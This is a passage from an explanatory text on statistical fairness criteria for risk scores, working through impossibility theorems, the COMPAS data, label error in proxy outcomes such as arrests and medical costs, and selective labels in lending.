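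The lending example shows how the proof works. Let m be the average score of repayers and n the average score of non-repayers, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of repayers, so

- Group 1: 600m + 400n = 600
- Group 2: 400m + 600n = 400

The first equation gives n = 1.5 × (1 − m), and the second gives n = 0.67 × (1 − m). Both can hold only if m = 1 and n = 0, which means every repayer scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

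Neither theorem implies the other, because Chouldechova assumes only predictive parity at one cutoff, which is weaker than calibration, while Kleinberg and colleagues assume only equal averages, which is weaker than separation. Their theorem also shows that full separation and full sufficiency conflict for any score, because a score that satisfies sufficiency becomes calibrated after relabelling, and separation implies equal averages. It holds however the score was produced, so it applies to a loan officer's judgement as much as to software.

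Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both separation and sufficiency, but they don't guarantee that a particular forecast will. When the outcome has more than two values, a forecast can sometimes satisfy both even if base rates differ between groups. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), Benger and Ligett give an example with three yes/no events, each with a chance of 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other. The outcome is which of the events happen, and the forecast gives only how many. This forecast satisfies both criteria, although it often doesn't determine the exact outcome.

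The conflict also requires both criteria to apply to the same forecast. A lender can use a calibrated score to make yes/no forecasts that satisfy separation, as the lotteries in the three-score example did.

### The COMPAS dispute

A positive outcome was good in the lending example, but in the COMPAS data it means a new arrest within two years. A false positive is therefore a person who was labeled higher risk but had no new arrest.

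ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. They kept people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated everything above 4, the vendor's "medium" and "high" categories, as higher risk. Their counts give these rates:

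| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of new arrest | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |
| False omission rate | 532 / 1,522 = 35% | 461 / 1,600 = 29% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the second and third rows. Northpointe replied with predictive values like those in the fourth row, and other researchers replied that COMPAS was calibrated. Chouldechova checked the same data and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher, but that the error rates differed across the whole range of cutoffs. The gap in error rates was still large at a cutoff of 7, which some critics preferred because they thought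 ProPublica's cutoff was too low.

Both sides' figures were right, and they are linked because a group's base rate and error rates together determine its PPV. If a revised tool gave black defendants the same error rates as white defendants, PPV would be about 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, a gap on Northpointe's measure. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Chouldechova tried such a change by reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants.

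Readers can easily mix up the rows of such a table. The same article mistakenly states that white defendants with a low-risk label were far more likely to face new charges than black defendants with similar scores. In ProPublica's counts, 29% of white defendants with a low-risk label did, compared with 35% of black defendants. The larger figure for white defendants, 48%, is the share of those with a new arrest who had a low-risk label.

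According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the two-year sample was also assembled incorrectly, which inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but hardly affects the error rates, as the formula implies. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, the lower base rate reduces the overall PPV from 61% to about 52%. None of these rates measures reoffending directly, because new arrests are only a proxy for new crimes.

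### An earlier round in educational testing

The 2016 dispute repeated one that psychologists had about college entrance and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Test Bias* (1966) set out Cleary's weaker version of sufficiency, and *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces what followed.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that Cleary's standard ignored how differing base rates affect selection. He proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. Rule P meets Thorndike's standard because it approves 600 people in group 1 and 400 in group 2, as many as would repay. Rule S does not, since it approves 560 and 440.

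Richard Darlington then wrote the competing standards as statements about correlations. Suppose the outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test. Cleary's standard then requires a correlation of 0.4 between the test and group membership (0.2 / 0.5), Thorndike's requires 0.2, and a third standard, which resembles separation, requires 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5). Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later for a different set of fairness conditions.

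Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values the same year without endorsing them. By 1976, Petersen and Novick had considered pairing the first condition with equal true negative rates and the second with equal negative predictive values. Work on such definitions then largely stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the lack of a clear basis for preferring one standard to another. Several researchers of the time had already concluded that the choice depended on value judgments that statistics could not settle.

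### The case for equal error rates

Separation draws attention to the people harmed by mistakes. Chouldechova calculates this harm for a simplified sentencing policy in which a high-risk label always leads to the longer of two sentences. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label adds 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants with no later arrest, black defendants would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. Among those with a later arrest, the gap would be 2.4 months.

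How much each error rate matters depends on what the prediction is used for. When officials use a risk tool to decide who gets extra support, for example, a false positive may benefit the person. An auditor should therefore find out what happens to people who receive each prediction before deciding which error rate to worry about.

The error rates also show whether an institution's uncertainty harms one group more than another. Nathan Srebro, a co-author of the equalized odds paper by Hardt and colleagues, told ProPublica that without equal error rates, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

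In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that equal predictive values concern what we should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how we should act. So she looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how an institution trades one kind of mistake against the other. In ProPublica's counts, there are 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants. Hellman treats a difference like this as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself, because it suggests that the institution may care less about wrongly burdening one group.

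One reply to Hellman is that the ratio of false positives to false negatives can differ between groups even when an institution weighs mistakes identically for everyone. In the three-score lending example, a cutoff of 0.4 for all applicants produces 7 false positives per false negative in group 1 and 4.3 in group 2. The lender makes the same trade-off for each applicant, but the ratios differ because the groups have different mixtures of scores. Having equal ratios is also different from satisfying separation. If we count people, the ratio is equal across groups under rule P, which violates separation, and unequal under rule S, which satisfies it. Hellman's argument supports looking at errors, but it doesn't show that both error rates must match.

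### The case for equal predictive values

A loan officer deciding on an application knows the applicant's score but not whether the applicant will repay. Separation compares people who would repay, whom nobody can identify in advance. Sufficiency compares people with the same score, so the officer can check it against the information available when deciding.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when a score doesn't satisfy sufficiency, a lender that knows this has a reason to treat applicants with the same score differently according to their group, which it wouldn't have if the score did satisfy sufficiency. For example, applicants with a score of 0.7 might repay 80% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in the other.

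This argument supports sufficiency of the score much more strongly than it supports predictive parity alone, because under rule P a positive forecast means the same thing in both groups but a negative forecast does not.

Both arguments also treat the outcome as a fair basis for decisions, whatever caused it. Suppose past discrimination left one group with less wealth, and its members therefore default more often. A forecast can satisfy sufficiency or separation and still pass that disadvantage on, because both criteria treat inability to repay as a legitimate reason for refusal. None of the three criteria discounts differences that result from past injustice. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a view of equality of opportunity on which decision makers should sometimes do so, even if it makes their decisions somewhat less accurate.

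### One cutoff, different rates

Some researchers reject both kinds of comparison as tests of whether a decision maker applies a double standard, and would instead ask whether people with the same risk get the same treatment. Robert Guion had a similar idea about hiring in 1966. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, he defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of success on the job unequal chances of being hired.

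A lender that knows every applicant's chance of repaying can meet this standard by using one cutoff for everyone, but error rates and predictive values may still differ between groups. Suppose that both groups have a base rate of 50% and that the lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 approved applicants | 90% chance each | 60% chance each |
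| 500 declined applicants | 10% chance each | 40% chance each |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 10% | 40% |

All four rates differ between groups, even though the lender uses accurate probabilities and a single cutoff, and approves each group at the same rate. The cutoff concerns applicants at the margin, whose chance of repaying is close to 50%, but the four rates are averages that also include applicants far above or below it. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

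Equalising the error rates would not clearly be fairer to the applicants. To give group 1 the same error rates as group 2, the lender could approve a random 62.5% of group 1's strong applicants and 37.5% of its weak ones. The lender would then turn away some people with a 90% chance of repaying and lend to some with a 10% chance.

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more general argument from this kind of case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias, and a forecaster who predicts each toss from the coin's bias. Nobody could predict the tosses better, and the forecaster doesn't use which room a person is in. Hedden considers these forecasts perfectly fair, but they can violate every common group criterion except calibration. He concludes that the other criteria, including equal error rates and predictive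 parity, are not necessary for fairness.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues reply in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that a coin's bias is a fact about that coin, whereas most forecasts about people come from data on other people who resemble them. In the lending table, Group 2's approved applicants may each have a 60% chance of repaying only in the sense that the lender can't tell them apart. With fuller credit histories, the lender might find that some of them have a 90% chance and the others 10%. Group 2's higher error rates would then come from sparse credit histories, and better data could reduce them. Hedden's example excludes this possibility by assuming that the forecaster already knows everything relevant.

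Error rates are useful evidence even if equal rates don't define fairness. A large gap between groups gives the checker a reason to ask whether the forecast is less informative about one group, and whether the lender could afford to improve it.

### How a lender can pass by ignoring information

Calibration has the opposite weakness, because a lender can satisfy it while deliberately using less information about one group. In the three-score example, group 2 has 200 people with a score of 0.9, 350 with 0.5 and 450 with 0.1. Suppose the lender stops using a feature that separates the 200 people at 0.9 from 200 of those at 0.1. These 400 people repay at an average rate of 50%, so the lender can give them all a score of 0.5 and remain calibrated.

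Group 2 now has 750 people with a score of 0.5, of whom 375 would repay, and 250 with a score of 0.1, of whom 25 would repay. The score is still calibrated by group, but with a cutoff of 0.6 the lender approves 500 people in group 1 and nobody in group 2. Before the change, it would have approved 200 people in group 2, of whom 180 would have repaid.

A lender could do this out of hostility or by never collecting the feature. A sufficiency test would not reveal either case, but the true positive rates would, since group 2's rate falls from 45% to zero while group 1's stays at 75%. The checker could also ask which available features the lender left out and whether adding them improves forecasts for group 2.

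A sensible check of a score therefore starts with calibration by group, because a failure there means the lender is misjudging some borrowers' risk and can usually correct it. The next step is to compare error rates and look for the source of any gap. If the gap comes from missing information, the remedy is better information. If it remains when the forecasts are about as good as they can be, the lender must decide whether the burden on one group justifies giving up some accuracy or calibration.

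### Settling for partial satisfaction

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, and a small difference in base rates may cause only a small conflict. If two groups had base rates of 51% and 49%, error rates like those of rule S would give predictive values of 80.6% and 79.4%, a difference many tolerances would allow. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or the score predicts almost perfectly.

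Benger and Ligett map the compromises available between the extremes. They measure a violation of separation by how much the forecast reveals about a person's group once the outcome is known, and a violation of sufficiency by how much the outcome reveals about group once the forecast is known. Both quantities are forms of mutual information, which statisticians can measure in bits and which is zero when two variables are independent. The two violations are linked:

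sufficiency violation = separation violation + I(A;Y) − I(A;R)

I(A;Y) is the mutual information between group and outcome, and I(A;R) is the mutual information between group and forecast. With base rates of 60% and 40%, I(A;Y) is 0.029 bits. At these base rates, rule S satisfies separation but violates sufficiency by 0.019 bits, rule F satisfies sufficiency but violates separation by 0.096 bits, and rule P violates each by 0.015 bits.

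If the applicants' features contain everything that group membership could reveal about the outcome, the lowest achievable sufficiency violation falls as the lender tolerates more separation violation, and it eventually reaches zero. This trade-off curve is convex, so it flattens as it approaches zero. A lender that starts from full sufficiency can therefore often reduce the separation violation by a fairly large amount by accepting a small sufficiency violation.

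If the features contain less information about group than the outcome does, no forecast based on them can satisfy sufficiency. In the lending example, this happens whenever the features contain less than 0.029 bits of information about group. Removing group and everything related to it from the data can therefore make sufficiency impossible.

Benger and Ligett also prove that if a vendor's score satisfies separation, anything a customer calculates from that score alone will satisfy it too, so the customer cannot trade some separation for sufficiency. Their measures, like the sufficiency gap of Liu and colleagues, are averages, so a small average violation may conceal a serious one in a small group.

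Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studies how much predictive value a forecast loses as it moves closer to separation, measuring that value as the information the forecast carries about the outcome. If the developer may randomise between forecasting rules, each further reduction of the same size in the separation violation removes at least as much information as the one before, so the last step to exact separation may remove the most. Xu finds no loss in some special cases, and gives conditions under which perfect separation limits a developer to what the features can predict without group membership.

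These curves describe the best possible forecasts, which a given team may be unable to build, and neither paper estimates how much harm the violations cause. Still, the curves weaken the claim that a lender must choose one criterion and abandon the other. A lender can compare several rules on both measures and explain why it prefers one rule.

### What the law requires

As of late 2026, neither EU law nor US federal law appears to prescribe separation, sufficiency or predictive parity. The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions. The Act sets no formula for comparing groups. Under EU equality directives, the test is whether an apparently neutral practice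 puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and whether the institution can justify it.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids it in employment, but neither names an error rate or predictive value to equalise. The best-known numerical guide is the "four-fifths rule" in the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule compares selection rates, so it is closer to independence than to any of the three criteria. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against neutral practices with unequal effects, but it did not repeal the statutes.

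US law restricts how an institution may pursue a criterion. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Federal credit rules also generally bar lenders from using characteristics such as race and sex to evaluate applicants. A lender that used group-specific cutoffs and lotteries to achieve separation could therefore break the law, even though no statute forbids the equal error rates that separation requires. Collecting better information about applicants whose outcomes the current score predicts poorly carries less of this risk.

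## Deciding which outcome counts as the true one

Separation, sufficiency and predictive parity all take the outcome Y as given. Before computing any of them, someone has to decide what Y stands for and find data that approximate it. Whether a forecast counts as fair can depend on that choice as much as on the choice of criterion.

### Stating the target outcome in full

A complete definition of the target outcome specifies an event, a time window and the decision under which the event would happen. "Repays the loan" leaves all three unspecified. A lender could instead define the outcome as "would have no payment 90 or more days late in the next 24 months if the lender granted $10,000 at its standard rate." With a 12-month window, someone who stops paying in month 18 would count as a repayer. At a higher interest rate, some repayers might default.

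The checker can then set this statement beside what the data record.

| Setting | Target outcome | Recorded outcome | Why they can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Would repay this loan if granted | Serious delinquency on any account | People fall behind on one debt and keep paying another |
| Pretrial release | Would commit an offence before trial if released | New arrest | Police miss many offences and sometimes arrest the wrong person |
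| Extra medical care | Need for care next year | Cost of care next year | Equally sick people receive different amounts of care |

A recorded outcome that stands in for the target is a proxy. Machine learning researchers call recorded outcomes "labels" and mistakes in them "label error" or "label noise".

The 2003 credit-score data have this problem, although researchers who use them usually write about "defaulters" and "non-defaulters". Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a fairness software package, quotes the official definition of the outcome, which counted people as bad risks if they were at least 90 days late on any account, or had a public record item or a new collection agency account. Someone who ignored a disputed phone bill but never missed a mortgage payment could therefore count as a defaulter. The word "default" is also ambiguous. In a 1996 article on home lending, the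 Federal Reserve noted that a loan is technically in default as soon as the borrower misses a payment, but used the word only for four narrower situations.

The published credit data give only totals by score and group, so they can't be used to calculate how often the proxy misclassifies members of each group. In lending records generally, there is reason to expect these error rates to differ between groups. Mitchell and colleagues point out that immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, and that some measures of past repayment cover only formal institutions. Such measures leave out many of the loans these borrowers repaid.

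### What label error does to rule S

Rule S satisfies separation, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Suppose the lender's files are correct for group 1 but list one in ten of group 2's true repayers as a defaulter, whatever the forecast. This affects 40 people: 32 of the 320 approved repayers and 8 of the 80 declined ones. (The example still assumes that the files contain some outcome for every applicant, including those the lender declined.)

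The table shows group 2's rates with the true outcomes, with these errors, and with the same number of errors all in one row of the four-cell table.

| Group 2 under rule S | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 320 / 400 = 80% | 120 / 600 = 20% | 320 / 440 = 72.7% | 80 / 560 = 14.3% |
| Errors unrelated to forecast | 288 / 360 = 80% | 152 / 640 = 23.75% | 288 / 440 = 65.5% | 72 / 560 = 12.9% |
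| All 40 errors among approved | 280 / 360 = 77.8% | 160 / 640 = 25% | 280 / 440 = 63.6% | 80 / 560 = 14.3% |
| All 40 errors among declined | 320 / 360 = 88.9% | 120 / 640 = 18.75% | 320 / 440 = 72.7% | 40 / 560 = 7.1% |

When the errors are unrelated to the forecast, the true positive rate stays at 80% because its numerator and denominator both shrink by a tenth. The false positive rate rises because the files count 40 repayers as defaulters, and the lender approved 80% of those 40. A checker who relied on the files would wrongly conclude that rule S violates separation. The checker would also overestimate the gap in positive predictive values, at 20 points instead of 13.

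Equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, is therefore robust to this kind of error. If the files instead listed some defaulters as repayers, the true positive rate would change while the false positive rate stayed the same, so equal opportunity would not be robust to that error.

Label error can also hide a violation. Suppose the lender approves 360 members of group 2, of whom 320 would repay, so the positive predictive value is 88.9%. If the files miss one in ten of these repayers, they record only 288, which lowers the measured value to 80%. If group 1's figure is also 80%, predictive parity appears to hold, although approved applicants in group 2 are considerably more likely to repay.

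It doesn't help much either if the files have the same error rate for both groups. If they also listed one in ten of group 1's repayers as defaulters, group 1's apparent false positive rate would be 128 / 460 = 27.8%, against 23.75% for group 2. Group 1 has more repayers, so more of its members would be wrongly listed as defaulters.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if noise rates are the same in all groups, a forecast that satisfies separation for the recorded outcome also has equal true positive rates for the true outcome. However, the proof assumes that the forecast adds no information about the true outcome once the recorded outcome is known. Rule S doesn't meet this assumption, because among group 2's apparent defaulters it approves 80% of those who would really repay and 20% of the others.

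The last two rows of the table show what happens when errors depend on the forecast. If all 40 are among approved applicants, rule S seems to treat group 2's repayers slightly worse than group 1's. If the 40 are all among declined applicants, it seems to treat them much better. In practice, a probation officer may supervise people with a high-risk label more closely and so detect more of their offences, which leaves most of the undetected offences among people with a low-risk label. To correct the results, the checker then needs to know where in the table the errors lie, not just the overall error rate for each group.

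### Fair for the proxy, unfair for the target

A score can satisfy sufficiency for a proxy but violate it for the target. Suppose that in each of two groups, 72% of the people with a certain score are recorded as having repaid. If group 1's records are correct but one in ten of group 2's repayers is wrongly recorded as not having repaid, the true repayment rates are 72% and 80%. At that score, group 2's members are better risks than group 1's, but no test that uses the records can detect the difference.

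Better training does not correct the errors in a proxy outcome. A well-trained model tends towards sufficiency for whatever outcome its developers train it on, so a model that predicts the proxy more accurately also reproduces its errors more closely.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a case of this kind in American health care. It studied a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme offering extra help with complex conditions. The score was meant to identify need, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs. The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

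The score was close to calibrated for costs but not for health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

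Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to reach, even for insured patients, and that distrust and discrimination also reduced the care Black patients received. When two patients have the same expected cost, the one from a group that gets less care for a given illness will on average be sicker. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

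Ordinary checks would probably have missed the problem with using cost to measure people's need for care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured outcome. Cost does measure the use of care well, but people with the same needs can use different amounts of care when their access to it is unequal.

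### Arrests as a measure of offending

Risk tools in criminal justice generally forecast new arrests, because courts have no record of offences that nobody reported or solved. Some researchers have treated arrests for violent crime as a nearly unbiased measure of offending, partly because police have less discretion over them than over drug or traffic arrests. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and police listed both as Black or White. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

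| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

Much of the lower arrest rate for Black offenders comes from geography. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, the arrest rate was 54%. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

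These differences would distort a risk tool used across the whole state. Suppose 40% of the people released in each city would commit one simple assault. At those arrest rates, about 22% of the people released in Nashville and 10% in Memphis would be arrested again. A tool perfectly calibrated to predict arrest could then give Memphis defendants scores about half as high as those of Nashville defendants, although both groups are equally likely to reoffend.

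When Fogliato and colleagues used regression to adjust for the circumstances of each crime, the link between the offender's race and the chance of arrest changed with the sample, so no single factor would correct the data. Arrest was generally more likely for White offenders when the victim was White, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. The FBI data also omit crimes that police never heard about. In a national survey for 2019, victims had reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police.

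Adding features to a model can improve its forecast of the proxy but worsen its forecast of the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, and so may be less likely to offend again. But a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will give that person the higher score, because heavy policing makes another arrest more likely.

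Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under a linearity condition, leaving out a feature improves the forecast of the target if, given the other features, the feature's correlations with the proxy and with the target have opposite signs. In their simulations, a model without neighbourhood predicted behaviour better when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour. A lender that hopes to close a gap in error rates by collecting more information should therefore first check how well its recorded outcome matches the one it cares about, since information that helps predict late payments can fail to help predict who would repay.

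### What a checker can do

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. An evaluator can investigate this by trying several proxies, verifying part of the data, and calculating how much error would change the verdict.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared proxies by training three new models on the same patients. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The share of Black patients in the top 3% of scores was 14.1%, 21.0% and 26.7% respectively. The models differed much less in how well they identified patients with high costs or many conditions, so overall accuracy was a poor guide to how much the choice of proxy mattered.

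The company that made the original score confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost outcome with an index combining cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, without any fairness constraint on the model.

A lender could similarly repeat the check with the outcome defined as 30, 60 or 90 days late, or count only the new loan instead of every account. If the result is the same each time, it is more credible, but the proxies may share an error. For example, diagnosed conditions and medical costs both depend on seeing a doctor. The blood tests and blood pressure readings in the hospital study are therefore a useful further check, although they too exist only for patients who were tested.

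Verifying a subsample gives more direct evidence. The checker picks some people at random and establishes their outcomes by a slower, more reliable method, such as going through their full payment histories. Since errors may depend on the forecast, the sample should cover every combination of group, forecast and recorded outcome. In the rule S example, the files list 152 approved members of group 2 as defaulters. If the checker verifies 76 of them and finds that 16 repaid, the best estimate is that 32 of the 152 did. Adding these to the 288 known repayers gives 320 / 440, the correct positive predictive value of 72.7%. The checker should also report the estimate's sampling error.

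For some outcomes, no such method exists. Researchers can ask people about crimes they have committed, but Fogliato and colleagues note that these surveys have mainly covered young people in particular places. The results may not apply to older defendants elsewhere.

### How much error would overturn the verdict

When verification is impossible, the checker can ask how large the errors would have to be to change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a method for this. Its simplest form assumes that only people who committed a new offence are arrested and that the records are correct for one group. In the other group, a share α of all members are "hidden" reoffenders, who committed a new offence but were not arrested again. The method finds the lowest and highest values each rate could take, depending on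 whether the hidden reoffenders were labelled high-risk or low-risk.

If the checker applies it to ProPublica's COMPAS counts and sets α to 12% of white defendants, or about 294 people, the two groups' reoffending rates would be equal.

| Rate | Black defendants, as recorded | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
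| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

The false positive rate would be lowest if all 294 hidden reoffenders had a high-risk label, at (349 − 294) / (1,488 − 294), or 5%. If none of them did, it would be 349 / 1,194, or 29%. Hidden reoffending on this scale could not remove either gap in error rates, but it could overturn the finding on predictive values. If COMPAS had labelled hidden reoffenders high-risk as often as it did reoffenders with an arrest, the positive predictive value for white defendants would be 77%, well above the 63% for black defendants.

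Findings about calibration were also sensitive to hidden reoffending. COMPAS passed a standard test of calibration by race, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it could fail if 20 people with the same risk score had reoffended without being arrested. If at most 10% of the true reoffenders at any score were hidden, 30 hidden reoffenders were enough. In data from Pennsylvania, the researchers' own risk score appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but that finding could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

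The results depend on which group has the hidden reoffenders. For drug crimes, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for these crimes. This supports placing the hidden reoffenders among white defendants. The arrest rates for assault and robbery support placing them among black defendants. A checker who doesn't know the mix of offences should run the calculation under each assumption.

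*Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) objects that researchers have tried this kind of analysis on only a few datasets, which do not represent the many forms that label noise can take. Its alternative is to add known amounts of error to data and observe the effect. This works well for comparing correction methods, but it can't measure how much error the original records contain.

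### When there may be no neutral outcome

Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a perfect record of crime would not be neutral, because crime rates also reflect how a society defines crime. Similarly, Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single, precise way to measure health. Deciding what stays on record can also be a moral choice. US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, and one pretrial tool stopped counting missed court appearances after a certain time. If there is no true outcome to compare forecasts with, it seems no one can know that a forecast was a "false positive".

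One reply is that the same doubt applies to using the forecast at all. If a court considers rearrest too distorted a measure to show which defendants the tool got wrong, it needs to explain why a forecast of rearrest is good enough to keep someone in jail.

Even given this reply, the doubts aren't equal in every case. A proxy can rank people well enough within a group and still mislead between groups, because comparing groups also requires its errors to be similar across them. For instance, medical cost identified many sick patients but understated the needs of Black patients. But an institution that uses one ranking for everyone is comparing the groups whether or not anyone checks its fairness. It should be able to say which outcome justifies that ranking, and the checker can then test the forecast against that outcome and plausible alternatives.

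## Finding out whose outcomes are missing

A real lender has no repayment records for the applicants it turned down. Likewise, misconduct before trial appears in the data only if a judge releases the defendant, and welfare fraud usually only if someone investigates. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. In its usual formulation, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), the decision-makers' own choices determine which outcomes enter the data, so the people with known outcomes are not a random sample of the people the forecast is about.

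A checker can find whose outcomes are missing by counting the people in each combination of group and forecast, and then how many of them have a recorded outcome. The criteria that can still be checked depend on which cells of the four-cell table the missing people would have filled, and that depends on how the decision relates to the forecast.

### When a positive forecast reveals the outcome

Suppose the lender approves exactly the applicants with a positive forecast. Its files then contain the full "approved" row of the table but only a total for the "declined" row. Under rule P, the lender sees that 480 of 600 approved applicants in group 1 repaid, as did 320 of 400 in group 2. The positive predictive value is 80% in both groups, so the lender can confirm predictive parity without knowing whether the people it declined would have repaid.

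Calculating the other three rates requires the declined row. Suppose 120 of group 1's 400 declined applicants would have repaid. The table shows two possibilities for group 2's 600 declined applicants.

| Rate | Group 1 | Group 2 if 80 of the declined would have repaid | Group 2 if 180 of the declined would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False omission rate | 30% | 13.3% | 30% |
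| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13.3% | 16% |

If the number is 80, the forecast satisfies equal opportunity but violates sufficiency, and if it is 180, the reverse is true. The lender's files are the same in both cases. The lender doesn't even know the groups' base rates, so it can't work out the rest from the formula that links base rates, error rates and predictive values.

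Software will still produce a number if a checker runs it on the approved applicants alone. Everyone in that dataset has a positive forecast, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both 100% in both groups. Separation appears to hold perfectly, and it would appear to do so even if the lender had approved its applicants by lottery or refused nearly all of group 2. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero, whatever the gap in the whole population, so a developer who trains a system to reduce the gap measured among accepted people has nothing to reduce.

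Valdrighi and colleagues also consider the difference between the groups' base rates, which can mislead in a less obvious way. A lender could eliminate this difference among borrowers by choosing people from each group who repay at the same rate, but the difference among all applicants would not change.

A lender with a score can learn somewhat more. In the three-score example, a lender that used a cutoff of 0.4 has outcomes for everyone who scored 0.5 or 0.9, so it can check calibration by group at those two scores. It can also calculate the positive predictive value of a stricter cutoff, because everyone above that cutoff received a loan. It cannot do this for a cutoff low enough to include people who scored 0.1, because it has never lent to them.

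The stricter rule's true positive rate is still wrong when calculated from borrowers alone. With a cutoff of 0.6, the rule would approve 450 of group 1's 575 borrowers who repaid (78%) and 180 of group 2's 355 (51%). Among all repayers, the rates are 75% and 45%.

### When a positive forecast hides the outcome

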